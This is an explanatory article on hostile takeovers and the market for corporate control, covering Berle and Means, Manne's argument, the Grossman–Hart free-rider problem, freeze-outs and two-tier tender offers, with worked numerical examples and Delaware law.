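# Hostile takeovers and the market for corporate control as a way for owners to regain power over managers

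## How shareholders own a company without controlling it

A hostile takeover is the acquisition of a company against the wishes of its board of directors. The bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders for more than the market price, then uses the votes attached to those shares to install new management. Hostile takeovers are the most combative part of the market for corporate control, in which buyers and management teams acquire voting shares to compete for the right to run companies. American bidders began using hostile takeovers in earnest in the late 1950s, and by the 1980s they were targeting some of the country's largest companies. Critics thought financiers were rearranging ownership without creating anything of value. Defenders thought takeovers gave the owners of a large company a practical way to dismiss its managers, which they had long been said to lack.

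### What a share gives its holder

A share carries a claim on the company's profits, a vote, and the right to sell both. Lenders, employees and suppliers are paid before shareholders, who receive a dividend only when the board declares one. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share has one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders can sell listed shares without anyone's permission.

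Shareholders cannot direct the business. Someone who owns a tenth of an airline cannot order it to drop a route. Only the board has the authority to manage, and every American state has a provision to that effect, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. In Delaware, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that the board either manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect directors once a year, the directors appoint the chief executive and other officers, and the officers make nearly all the decisions. Shareholders also vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers and amendments to the charter.

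On paper, shareholders have strong power over directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, with or without cause. The usual exception is a company with a staggered board, where only some of the directors, usually a third, come up for election each year. By default, shareholders can remove those directors only for cause. Other rules make shareholders' power harder to use. Only the board, or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting, so shareholders who want change may have to wait for the annual one. Directors also need only a plurality to win election, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. A candidate with no opponent can therefore win with a single vote, and candidates almost never have opponents, as the management scholar Jerry Davis (2026) observes in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*

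Delaware corporate law governs most large American companies, wherever they have their headquarters. A company can incorporate in any state, and courts generally apply that state's law to disputes among its shareholders, directors and officers. Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The Division attributes this to the state's flexible statute, specialist business court (the Court of Chancery), expert local lawyers and quick filing office.

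Other states could copy most of that, but a big state cannot easily copy Delaware's dependence on the business. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in 1985 that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". Justin Fox quotes Romano in Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) and puts the taxes and fees from resident businesses at 26.6% of Delaware's net revenue in the year to June 2026.

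Some companies have left Delaware, including Tesla, which left after a Delaware judge voided Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package in 2024. *DExit Trends* (Analysis Group, 2026) counted a net loss of 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, compared with a net gain of four in the previous two years. The law firm Foley saw no material slowing in departures by early 2026. But Delaware's corporate law is still the one to learn first, because new companies keep incorporating there. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Verstein, 2026) found a sharp rise in new incorporations, and the state counted 74,716 new corporations in 2025, up from 58,313 in 2024.

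### Berle and Means

In 1932 Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which made "the separation of ownership and control" a standard phrase. Means had already set out the statistics in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

Means defined control as the power to choose a majority of the board. An owner of 51% of the shares has that power by law, and an owner of 15% may have it in practice if the other shares are spread among thousands of people who accept that owner's choices. Where nobody holds that much, the managers have the power. Means classified the 200 largest American nonfinancial corporations by who controlled them at the end of 1929. Managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Individuals or small groups who owned at least half of the stock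 controlled 11% of the companies, with 6% of the wealth. Minority holders, or people using legal devices such as chains of holding companies, controlled nearly all the rest.

These figures are rough. Means had reasonably reliable information on about two-thirds of the companies and called many of the classifications careful guesses. Still, no company in the management column had a known dominant holder with more than 5% of the votes, so only large errors would change the overall pattern.

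The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. A congressional committee had traced its real owners through the brokers' books. The largest holder, a savings and loan association for the railroad's employees, had 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7%. No director held as much as 0.1%.

Means argued that managers in effect choose the directors through the proxy, a form by which a shareholder hands the vote to someone else. Few small holders will travel to an annual meeting where their votes count for next to nothing. Management sends them a form that transfers their votes to a committee it has picked, and they sign it or throw it away. Either way, the committee elects the directors, and the directors keep the managers in their jobs. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope names the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next Pope.

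Historians have since questioned this account. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed the dispute and accepted that American companies never followed a single pattern, but concluded that the separation of ownership and control remains the right reference point for them. Ownership has also become concentrated again, in a way Berle and Means did not describe. According to Davis, three index fund managers together hold about a quarter of the average American corporation. They hold it on behalf of millions of savers, who have about as little influence over the board as the railroad's shareholders had.

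### Why a small holder does not fight

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and its managers run it badly. A campaign to replace them would cost $10 million, and better managers would add $100 million to the company's value, so the campaign would be a good investment for the shareholders as a group. But a shareholder with 0.01% of the shares, a holding worth $100,000, would have to spend $10 million to run the campaign alone and would gain only $10,000 from its success.

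More generally, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares comes out ahead by fighting only if

*s* × *p* × *G* > *C*

where *G* is the gain to the whole company, *p* the chance of winning and *C* the cost of the campaign. With victory certain, the break-even stake in the example is 10%. At even odds it is 20%. If the same sums had applied at the Pennsylvania Railroad, its largest shareholder would have stood to gain $340,000, and its twenty largest together $2.7 million, which is barely a quarter of the bill.

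Shareholders could split the bill, but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose ten thousand holders of 0.01% could each put in $1,000 and get back $10,000. No single $1,000 decides whether the campaign goes ahead, so a holder who keeps the money still collects the $10,000 if the others pay, and loses nothing if they don't. If everyone reasons this way, there is no campaign. Even an evening spent reading the candidates' papers is hard to justify for one ten-thousandth of the votes. The managers don't have this problem because, as Means noted, they can charge the cost of their defence to the company.

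A shareholder with a large enough stake can still win. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family and charities held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense and hired eminent lawyers. Stewart courted the 16,000 employees who owned stock, and the company declared a 50% stock dividend at a time that helped him. Four days before the election both sides were claiming a majority. Rockefeller won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means doubted that anyone with less prestige could have won with that stake. The formula gives some support to his view, because with the invented sums above, a holder of 14.5% needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning for the fight to be worth the expense.

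### Agency costs and entrenchment

Investors have accepted this lack of control for a century, which suggests they benefit from it. The US president's economic advisers, in a 1985 chapter titled *The Market for Corporate Control*, called the delegation to managers "highly efficient". Managers can specialise, and investors can spread their savings over many companies without learning to run any of them. But managers and owners have different interests. Shareholders mostly want a higher share price, while managers also want to keep their jobs, preferably at a company that stays independent.

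Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined these as what owners spend on watching their managers, what managers spend on proving their good faith, and whatever loss remains. Most of the missing $100 million in the example is this remaining loss. Jensen, Meckling and their followers also explained why it is often smaller than Berle and Means might suggest. Davis lists the checks they found: executives own shares, directors have reputations to lose, accountants audit the books, and analysts read them.

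Most of these checks affect a manager's motives or what outsiders can see. They do much less about a manager who is sincerely wrong. The 1985 chapter argues that a management team that wrongly believes it is maximising the company's value will never change course on its own, however closely its pay tracks the share price. Davis argues more bluntly that the whole system depends on somebody being able to replace a chief executive who fails.

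Managers are entrenched when owners cannot remove them at a reasonable cost, regardless of how they perform. Even excellent managers can be entrenched, but owners feel the effect only once performance slips. Managers sometimes entrench themselves on purpose, for instance by creating a class of shares with extra votes. The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers were entrenched without any such step because its stock was so widely dispersed.

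### Latent rights and the ways to use them

The railroad's shareholders had never lost their votes, and a majority of them could have thrown out the board at any annual election. They held a latent ownership right, which is a legal power that owners have but do not use, usually because acting alone costs each of them more than it returns. They could have used their rights by voting the directors out, selling to someone who would, or suing, and lacked only an individual incentive to do so. This left them better off than people who bought non-voting stock, who had no vote to use.

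Small shareholders gain little from voting, as calculated above, and the same is partly true of suing. Damages for harm to the company normally go to the company, so a holder of 0.01% again gets only 0.01% of the benefit, although lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds often bear the cost. A bigger obstacle is that American judges presume directors make business decisions in good faith and on proper information. Shareholders can therefore use lawsuits to challenge self-dealing, but have almost no chance of winning one over a mediocre strategy.

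Delaware has recently narrowed this route as well. Rock and Kahan (2026), in *The New Political Economy*, describe changes in 2025 that restricted shareholders' access to company records and gave controlling shareholders a safe harbour for certain deals with their own companies. Under the amended Delaware Code, many such deals are now proof against damages if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. (Deals that take the company private need a vote of the disinterested shareholders too.)

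Shareholders' remaining option is to sell. Selling to another small investor changes nothing, since the new holder faces the same costs and benefits as the old one. But a buyer who is collecting votes and acquires 60% of the shares keeps $60 million of the $100 million improvement, and so has good reason to spend $10 million on getting it. Klein (1995) recounts in *Mergers and Acquisitions* that the law professor Henry Manne based a reply to Berle and Means on this possibility in 1965.

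Control of a company with scattered owners can change hands by negotiated merger, tender offer or proxy fight, and only the merger needs the board's consent. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, the board must adopt a resolution approving the merger agreement and declaring it advisable before the shareholders vote on it. The merger then needs the votes of a majority of all outstanding shares. Shareholders can therefore reject a merger, but they cannot carry one out without the board's approval.

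A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. The directors may advise against it, but each shareholder decides whether to sell. In a proxy fight, a dissident asks shareholders to vote out directors and elect the dissident's candidates. A proxy fight can also go ahead over the board's objections, and the dissident does not have to buy the company. But the dissident pays for the campaign and gains only on the shares he or she already owns, as in Rockefeller's case.

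Bidders often combine these methods. A friendly buyer may sign a merger agreement and then make a tender offer, which spares both companies a shareholder vote if enough holders accept. A hostile bidder who wants the whole company also needs a merger eventually, because some shareholders will never answer a tender offer. A merger requires a board resolution, so the bidder has to win the votes, replace the directors, and have the new directors adopt the resolution that the old ones refused. If directors serve staggered three-year terms and shareholders can remove them only for cause, even a bidder with most of the votes may have to win two annual elections before holding most of the seats.

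## Manne's argument that control is bought and sold

In the early 1960s economists studied mergers mainly for their effect on competition, asking whether two companies were combining to cut costs or to raise prices. Henry Manne's *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965) argued that control of a company can itself be a valuable asset, and that someone may buy a company to gain it even if the purchase brings no economies of scale or monopoly profit. Manne had first used the phrase "the market for corporate control" a year earlier, in an essay honouring Adolf Berle, according to Carney's *The Legacy of "The Market for Corporate Control"* (1999).

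### The argument in steps

Manne restated the argument in *Cash Tender Offers for Shares* (1967), an attack on a plan to regulate takeover bids. Suppose a listed company has poor managers. Some shareholders sell, and the share price falls until it reflects the poor management. Outsiders who think they could run the company better expect the shares to be worth more under their management. They buy enough shares to take control, replace the managers and profit as the shares rise. They may then sell their shares or liquidate the company rather than stay to run it. People called such buyers raiders (investors who bid for companies against their boards' wishes, or threaten to), but Manne thought "corporate garbagemen" might be more accurate for those who didn't stay.

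In the last step of Manne's argument, managers of companies that nobody bids for know that they too could lose their jobs in a takeover, so they try to keep their share price high compared with others in their industry. Manne thought this pressure worked even on managers who did not understand it. On this basis he claimed in 1965 that the market for corporate control gives small shareholders "both power and protection commensurate with their interest in corporate affairs". By 1967 he was arguing that nothing else could keep managers' interests in line with those of small shareholders in the long run. His 1962 article was more moderate and, as Carney describes it, also gave weight to competition in product markets and among managers for jobs.

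### Who gains from a bid at $50

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $40 each, and so a market value of $4 billion. Under better managers, each share would be worth $60 and the company $6 billion. A bidder offers $50 a share. The takeover premium, the amount by which a bid exceeds the share price before the bid, is $10 a share, or 25%.

If everyone sells and the new managers succeed, the sellers and the buyer each gain $1 billion. The division changes if the buyer takes fewer shares or is wrong about the new managers. The sums below exclude the costs of bidding.

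| What happens | Shareholders who sell | Shareholders who stay | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes all the shares, which rise to $60 | +$1 billion | None left | +$1 billion |
| Buyer takes 60 million shares, which rise to $60 | +$600 million | +$800 million | +$600 million |
| Buyer takes all the shares, which stay worth $40 | +$1 billion | None left | −$1 billion |

In a proxy fight at the same company, a dissident with 1% of the shares who wins and installs the better managers gains $20 million, while the other shareholders gain $1.98 billion. The buyer of the whole company gains fifty times as much as the dissident, even after giving half the improvement to the sellers. But the buyer needs $5 billion, and if the shares will end up at either $60 or $40, the bid makes sense only if $60 is the more likely outcome.

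The example also shows how far the threat of a bid can discipline managers. Suppose shareholders insist on a 25% premium and bidding costs $2 a share. A bid is then profitable only if the market price is below $46.40. Managers who raise the price from $40 to $47 are safe, even though better managers could make the shares worth $13 more. Manne accepted this kind of limit. According to Carney, he observed in 1962 that nothing will change where removing an agency cost would cost more than the agency cost itself.

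In 1966 Manuel Cohen, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, questioned whether shareholders who sell to a bidder get a fair share. He imagined a bidder who offered $6 for shares trading at $5, knowing that they would fetch $15 if the company were liquidated, and asked how shareholders could judge the offer without knowing the bidder's plans. Manne replied that the shareholders were really choosing between $6 and $5. Nobody would get the $15 unless someone found the opportunity and acted on it, and bidders would stop looking if they had to give away what they found. He was happy, though, for rival bidders to push the price up.

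This reply shows that the bidder must keep some profit, but not how much. In the example, a bidder with costs of $2 a share would still make $1 a share at a price of $57. The sellers could therefore get well over $50 before the bid stopped being worthwhile, at least if the bidder was sure of success. Congress sided with Cohen and in 1968 passed the Williams Act, which made bidders disclose their plans.

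### Four premises

The argument assumes that share prices track the quality of management, that a better team exists, that outsiders can buy the votes, and that the buyer will use them to raise the company's value.

Manne called a company "poorly managed" whenever some feasible alternative would produce a higher share price. Bad management then lowers the price by definition, which makes his premise about prices look safer than it is. His argument needs the claim that investors can usually tell good managers from bad ones and trade accordingly. The obvious objection is that most people who trade shares know very little about the company. Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, points to a footnote in the 1965 article where Manne raised this objection and replied that "intelligence rather than ignorance ultimately determines the course of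 individual share prices". Finance economists later developed this idea into the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices quickly absorb the available information.

Prices that adjust quickly can still be inaccurate. Armour and Cheffins (2016), in *Stock Market Prices and the Market for Corporate Control*, point out that if a company publishes little, its share price can reflect every published fact and still be a crude guide to its value. Manne could reply that bidders only need prices accurate enough to suggest which companies to investigate. That seems right when a price is slightly off, but it doesn't help if the company in the example is already worth $60 a share under its present managers and investors have undervalued it. A bidder who notices makes the same $1 billion, but replacing the managers adds no value, and the sellers would have done better to wait.

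One of Manne's own cases shows how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. In 1949 the financier Louis Wolfson took over the Capital Transit Company in Washington, D.C. The company held far more cash than it needed and paid low dividends, and most observers blamed the dividends for its low share price. Manne argued that if low dividends had been the only problem, investors who preferred capital gains would have bought the shares and held the price up. Earnings had been declining since 1941, with a sizable deficit in 1947, so he concluded that investors must have expected the managers to use up the cash in inefficient operations. His explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the market had priced the company correctly, which is the point in dispute.

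Manne assumes that a better team exists but, as McChesney (1999) notes in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, never explains what the new managers would do to make the company more valuable. McChesney compares Manne's buyer to an entrepreneur who spots a possibility that everyone else has missed. If that comparison holds, nobody could describe the improvement in advance, and the bidder's willingness to pay has to serve as the evidence for it. Jonathan Macey of Yale Law School, writing for Econlib, adds that a bidder who is wrong has merely overpaid, and that the target's shareholders keep the premium.

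The sellers are protected, as Macey argues, but the takeover can still do harm. If the new managers are so bad that the shares fall to $30, the sellers gain $1 billion, the buyer loses $2 billion, and the company is worth $1 billion less than before. The argument therefore holds only if bidders are right more often than wrong, which is an empirical question. One review of the evidence, *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all".

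Manne's 1964 essay treated a share as an investment bundled with a vote. Carney explains that, on this view, the vote gains value as bad management reduces the value of the investment. In one example, a buyer who pays $50 for a share pays $40 for the investment and $10 for the vote. If the managers let the price fall to $30, a buyer could afford to pay up to $30 for the vote.

The main objection is that directors can obstruct a sale of control. Manne expected them to demand "side payments" of some kind from the buyer for approving a merger. His answer was the tender offer, which bypasses directors. He predicted that shareholders would receive higher premiums in tender offers than in mergers, and later studies found that they did. But small shareholders may refuse a tender offer because they would gain $20 a share by staying and only $10 by selling. Financing was also a problem in 1965, when,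 as Manne noted, American commercial banks generally could not lend for takeovers. Of the four premises, this one is the most vulnerable to changes in the law, since legislators and judges decide what a buyer of votes may do with them.

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many legal scholars saw the sale of control mainly as a chance for new managers to steal from shareholders. Carney finds it ironic that the same scholars complained about managers who answered to nobody. Manne thought that dishonest raiders were very rare and that the criminal law could deal with them. He also argued that anyone who kept breaking up healthy businesses would lose money, because the pieces would be worth less than the whole.

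This works best for a buyer who owns the entire company. Suppose the buyer in the example holds only 51 million shares and has the company overpay by $100 million for something else the buyer owns. The buyer bears $51 million of the loss as a shareholder and ends up $49 million better off, at the other shareholders' expense. Lawsuits over self-dealing give those shareholders some protection.

The problem is deeper when the buyer is itself a large company with scattered shareholders, because its managers are spending other people's money. The Boston Fed's account of a conference on mergers describes a group of economists who suspected that empire-building and the pursuit of market power lay behind many acquisitions. One reply, following Manne's logic, is that managers who overpay for acquisitions will depress their own company's share price and attract a takeover bid for it. But that requires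 a second buyer with better motives than the first, so the premise about loyalty must still hold for at least one buyer.

### In what sense selling is reclaiming

Before the $50 bid, the shareholders in the example had all the votes but no practical way to use them. They then sold their shares, and the votes with them, for $5 billion. If they regained anything, it was half of the value that the managers were failing to produce. Control moved from the managers to the new owner, because the sale gave the votes to someone whose stake is large enough to make using them worthwhile.

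Manne would not have seen this as a loss, because he thought of shareholders as specialists in bearing risk who had never wanted to run companies. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the same argument in 1983. They wrote, as quoted in Levit's *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2023), that shareholders' interests are "protected not by voting, but by the market for stock". In the example, someone with 10,000 shares collects an extra $100,000 for accepting an offer and doesn't need to read any candidate's papers. This protection is proportional to the holder's stake, as Manne promised. But "power" is too strong a word for it, because the shareholder can only sell the vote to someone who has a use for it.

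The idea that owners regain power fits better at companies that never receive a bid. If the threat of a takeover works there, shareholders keep their votes and get managers who pay more attention to them. Manne expected some buyers to improve a company after taking it over and then sell their shares. If they sell to thousands of small investors, the company again has scattered owners who cannot easily remove its managers.

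### Control contests before 1965

Manne was describing a practice that was already decades old. Armour and Cheffins searched American newspapers for attempts to take control of public companies between 1900 and 1965 and found 158 hostile attempts to buy control, or fewer than three a year. In 92 of these, the bidder tried to buy enough shares on the stock market. The other 66 were tender offers, 55 for cash and 11 for the bidder's own shares. The search will have missed contests at small companies that the newspapers ignored. Even so, the number is low for a threat that was supposed to discipline every manager, although contests became more common over the period.

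Many of the early targets were railways. Armour and Cheffins explain in *The Origins of the Market for Corporate Control* that railways had unusually scattered shareholders and, under an 1887 law, had to file annual reports with a federal commission. Most industrial companies published very little. Bidders thus chose companies whose votes they could buy and whose reports they could read, as one would expect from Manne's argument.

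The buyers' motives are harder to fit to Manne's argument. Between 1902 and 1904, John W. Gates, a barbed-wire magnate known as "Bet-a-Million" for his gambling, and his allies won control of three railways by buying shares on the open market, and sold the controlling stake each time. Manne allowed for buyers who later sold, but expected them to improve the company first.

Two other findings fit Manne's account less well. He called the proxy fight the least used way of taking control, yet Armour and Cheffins counted 398 proxy fights for control of a board, more than twice the number of hostile purchases. They say more research is needed to explain why proxy fights were so popular, though part of the reason was surely that they required less money. Hostile purchases also came in waves that roughly followed mergers in general, and they almost disappeared in the 1930s and 1940s. For about twenty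 years, starting around when Berle and Means published their book, managers had little reason to fear that a buyer would remove them.

When hostile purchases returned in the 1950s, bidders had turned from buying on the stock market to making tender offers. Heavy buying on the market tends to push up the price, and Armour and Cheffins argue that this had become harder to avoid. Companies now published more, so investors could more easily guess that a bidder was behind an unexplained rise, and bidders had fewer ways to disguise their purchases by manipulating the price. With a tender offer, the bidder could name a single price and walk away if too few shareholders accepted. In the earliest clear cash tender offer that Armour and Cheffins found, Hayes Manufacturing offered $25 a share in September 1944 for 160,000 shares of another manufacturer, Farrel-Birmingham, and withdrew that November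 because too few holders would sell.

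## Why small shareholders may refuse a bid that would help them

The Farrel-Birmingham shareholders who turned down Hayes's $25 in 1944 may have thought the price too low. Small shareholders can also have good reason to refuse an offer that would leave all of them better off. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used this point to challenge the idea that bids discipline managers. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) rejects as "false" the common belief that a company with scattered owners is vulnerable to a takeover if its managers neglect them.

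### Why the $50 bid fails

The company in the earlier example has 100 million shares trading at $40, which would be worth $60 each under better managers. A bidder offers $50 for every share if the holders of at least half the shares accept. In this example, bidding costs $2 a share, or $200 million in all, everyone knows these figures, and no shareholder is big enough to affect the result.

If too few holders accept, the offer lapses and everyone still has shares worth $40. If enough accept, those who sold get $50 a share, while the others keep shares worth $60. Keeping the shares is therefore never worse than selling, and may be $10 a share better. So everyone keeps them, the bid fails, and each holder misses a gain of $10 a share despite having acted sensibly.

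More generally, a holder who expects the bid to succeed and the shares to be worth *v* afterwards will sell only at *v* or more. A bidder who pays *v* makes nothing on the shares, so it loses the cost of bidding, *c*. Anyone who foresees this won't bid. A larger improvement doesn't help, because if the new managers could make the shares worth $100, holders would wait for $100. Keeping the plans secret doesn't help much either. As Burkart and Panunzi (2006) point out in *Takeovers*, a bidder would lose money by paying more than the shares will be worth, so shareholders can infer from any offer that they will be worth more than the offer price.

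Each small shareholder gains by refusing to sell and sharing in the bidder's improvements, so bids that would help all of them can fail. This is the free-rider problem in takeovers. Manne argued that a buyer could avoid the free-riding that defeats election campaigns by buying the shares that would gain value. Grossman and Hart replied that shareholders won't sell those shares for less than the full value of the improvements.

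### Buying shares before the bid

A bidder can still profit from a toehold, a stake bought at the market price before the bid is public. Suppose the bidder buys 10% of the company at $40 a share and then offers everyone else the full $60. The shares bought in the offer bring no profit, but the 10 million shares in the toehold rise by $20 each, a gain of $200 million. That just covers the cost of bidding, so a slightly larger toehold would make the bid profitable. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) models companies with one large minority shareholder and finds that such a holder partly solves the free-rider problem.

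The bidder is now in much the same position as Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana, gaining only on the shares already in hand. (An activist fund, which buys a minority stake and presses for changes, has the same problem, as *Activism and Takeovers* observes.)

It is hard for a bidder to buy 10% of a company's shares without being noticed. Heavy buying pushes up the price, and if the toehold costs $50 a share on average, the gain falls to $100 million. Disclosure rules also make this harder, because holders who learn that a bidder is buying will want more for their shares. Bidders for American companies typically began with less than 5%, according to *Front-End Loaded, Two-Tiered Tender Offers* (Prentice, 1989). In the example, a 5% stake would recover only half the cost of bidding.

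Laxer disclosure rules would encourage more bids, but at the expense of people who sell at $40 without knowing that a bid is coming. Toeholds seem to help in practice. Studies that Burkart and Panunzi review found that bidders with them made more money and succeeded more often.

### Making it less attractive to stay

Grossman and Hart proposed that a company's charter let a successful bidder take some value from shareholders who keep their shares. If the bidder may take *d* per share, a kept share is worth only *v* − *d*. The lowest successful bid is then the larger of *v* − *d* and the current price.

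At *d* = $8, keeping a share is worth $52, so a bid of $52 can succeed. The bidder makes $8 a share before the cost of bidding, and $600 million in total after it. At *d* = $2, the bid has to be $58, and the bidder breaks even after the cost of bidding. At *d* = $25, keeping a share is worth $35, but Grossman and Hart ruled out bids below what the company is worth under its present managers. The bidder therefore pays $40 a share and keeps the entire improvement.

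The prospect of self-dealing makes the bid possible, although self-dealing by a new owner is normally a danger to the remaining shareholders. If the law lets the bidder take $8 of a $20 improvement, shareholders get the other $12. Under a complete ban they would get nothing from the bid, because nobody would make the improvement.

Grossman and Hart went further, finding that companies would be worth most, counting the bidder's profits, if there were no limit on what a bidder could take, because managers would then face the greatest threat. This result depends heavily on the rule against low bids. *The Foundations of Freezeout Laws in Takeovers* (Amihud, Kahan and Sundaram, 2003) objects that a court could hardly observe what a company is worth under its present managers. Without the rule, a bidder who may take $25 a share could offer $36, and shareholders who expected the bid to succeed would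 accept it rather than be left with $35. In any case, American law forbids a controlling shareholder to take money from the others in this way.

Debt can have a similar effect. Suppose the bidder borrows $800 million to pay for the shares and the company ends up owing it. That is $8 a share, so shareholders who didn't sell have shares worth $52 each, and a bid of $52 can succeed without any self-dealing after the takeover.

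The usual legal device in America is the freeze-out merger. The bidder makes a tender offer for all the shares, conditional on getting a majority, and announces that a merger will follow. Once in control, the bidder merges the target with a shell company, and the merger converts every remaining share into a right to the offer price. A shareholder who refuses $50 therefore gets $50 anyway, slightly later. Since shareholders can't keep their shares to collect $60, they have no reason to hold out. Amihud and colleagues found this pattern in all 13 tender offers that outside bidders made for American companies between January and May 2002.

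Shareholders who object can ask a court to appraise their shares, but Delaware judges leave out any value that comes from the merger itself. A holder whose shares traded at $40 before the bid has little hope of getting more than the $50 on offer. Suing the bidder for unfairness is also unlikely to succeed, since a judge would give weight to the fact that most shareholders had accepted the same price. European rules are stricter about when a bidder can force out the remaining shareholders. The EU's takeover directive requires the bidder to hold 90% of the equity, and member states may raise the threshold to 95% in some circumstances.

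In theory, freeze-outs should allow a bid a cent above $40 to succeed, so takeover premiums should be close to zero. But according to Burkart and Panunzi, shareholders of American targets typically gain between 15% and 30%. They take this as a sign that bidders have little scope to take value from shareholders, as Grossman and Hart feared. Amihud and colleagues attribute the premiums to competition between bidders. High premiums are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

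These models leave out a difficulty for hostile bidders, which is that the target's board must pass a resolution for the merger. If the bidder takes control but the merger is years away, shareholders who keep their shares can share in the improvement in the meantime. Any delay therefore brings back part of the free-rider problem.

### When one holder can tip the result

A single shareholder's decision can determine whether a bid succeeds, although Grossman and Hart assumed it could not. Suppose a company has three equal shareholders, and a bidder who needs two of them to sell offers $50 a share. If two agree, each knows that backing out would sink the bid and leave them with shares worth $40, so both sell. The third keeps their shares, which are then worth $60 each. In *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1985) call sellers like these two pivotal, and show that a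 bidder can rely on pivotal sellers to succeed whenever the number of shareholders is finite.

The bidder can even make each shareholder's decision pivotal by offering slightly more than $40 a share on condition that every shareholder tenders all their shares. Any refusal would then defeat the bid, so all of them accept and the bidder keeps nearly all of the $2 billion improvement. This is sound as game theory, but among thousands of shareholders some will never read the offer, so the condition would not be met.

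At the other extreme, the bidder can promise to buy whatever shares are offered, even if they are too few for control. The outcome of a $50 bid of this kind must be uncertain. If shareholders were sure it would fail, they would sell, because $50 is more than the $40 their shares would be worth. If they were sure it would succeed, they would hold out for the $60 their shares would then be worth, as Grossman and Hart argued. Bebchuk (1988), in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*, proved that any such bid between $40 and $60 has some chance of success and gives the bidder a positive expected profit before costs.

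But the bidder's profit can be tiny. Suppose 100 million people own one share each. If each sells with a probability of about one half, the bid has an even chance of success, and each owner is indifferent between selling at $50 and keeping the share. The bidder ends up either with slightly more than half the shares, gaining about $500 million, or with slightly less than half, losing about $500 million. By Bagnoli and Lipman's formula, the average profit is about $80,000, compared with bidding costs of $200 million.

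With a hundred equal holders who sell everything or nothing, the same formula gives about $80 million, which is still too little. With ten, it gives nearly $250 million, enough to make the bid worthwhile. So this kind of bid works best at companies with few owners, who could more easily act together even without a bid. But most tender offers are conditional on success, according to *(Ir)responsible Takeovers* (Bond and Levit, 2024). The condition protects the bidder from the $500 million loss, but it also means that a holder who expects the bid to fail no longer gains by selling.

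Unequal holdings are a more serious challenge to Grossman and Hart's result. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992) argue in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?* that the result depends critically on every shareholder having an equal, indivisible stake. Where holdings are large and unequal, the bidder may capture a significant part of the improvement.

For example, a pension fund might own 8 million shares. If it sells half of them at $50 and the bid succeeds, it gains $40 million on the shares it sold and $80 million on those it kept. Selling nothing would earn it $40 million more if the bid succeeded anyway, but it would forgo the $120 million if its refusal made the bid fail. The fund should therefore sell half its shares if the chance that they decide the result is at least a third of the chance that the bid succeeds without them.

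Index funds have made ownership more concentrated again, so a model with some large shareholders, whose decisions can affect whether a bid succeeds, describes today's shareholders better than one in which each person holds a single share. The free-rider problem is probably less severe than it looked in 1980, though a large shareholder with that influence can also bargain for a higher price.

### When holders sell too readily

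In the early 1980s bidders found a way to press shareholders to sell rather than hold out. In a two-tier offer, the bidder pays one price, usually in cash, for enough shares to take control, and then pays less for the rest in a merger, often with bonds or other securities. Prentice gives the example of a bidder who offers $100 a share for half of a company and $50 for the other half, an average of $75, while a rival offers $80 for every share. The shareholders as a group should prefer the rival, but each has to consider what the others will do.

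The payoffs per share below assume that the two-tier bidder buys nothing unless shareholders offer at least half the shares, and buys the same proportion of each seller's shares if they offer more than it wants.

| What the other shareholders do | Holder sells to the two-tier bidder | Holder waits for the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all sell to the two-tier bidder | $75 | $50 |
| Just half sell to the two-tier bidder | $100 | $50 |
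| Too few sell to that bidder, and the rival wins | $80 | $80 |

Selling to the two-tier bidder is never worse than waiting, and can be $25 or $50 better. If all shareholders sell to that bidder for this reason, they each get $75 and the better offer fails. Bebchuk (1987) analysed this kind of distorted choice in *The Pressure to Tender*.

Prentice compares the shareholders to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who both confess although both would be better off if they stayed silent. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a suspect gains by confessing even if the other is sure to stay silent, whereas a shareholder who is sure that the others will wait gains nothing by selling. Shareholders who trusted one another could therefore defeat the offer, but thousands of strangers with a few weeks to decide have little reason for such trust.

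U.S. Steel made a very large two-tier bid for Marathon Oil, whose board had welcomed it as an alternative to Mobil. It offered $125 a share in cash for some shares, followed by notes worth about $85 a share for the rest. Some shareholders sued, arguing that the offer coerced them into selling. The court replied that Congress had meant to regulate tender offers mainly by requiring disclosure. Disclosure did not hinder a two-tier bidder, who wanted every shareholder to know about the lower price. In a similar case over a bid for Bendix, the judge remarked that if the offer was coercive, it was only because "its two-tier structure is revealed all too well".

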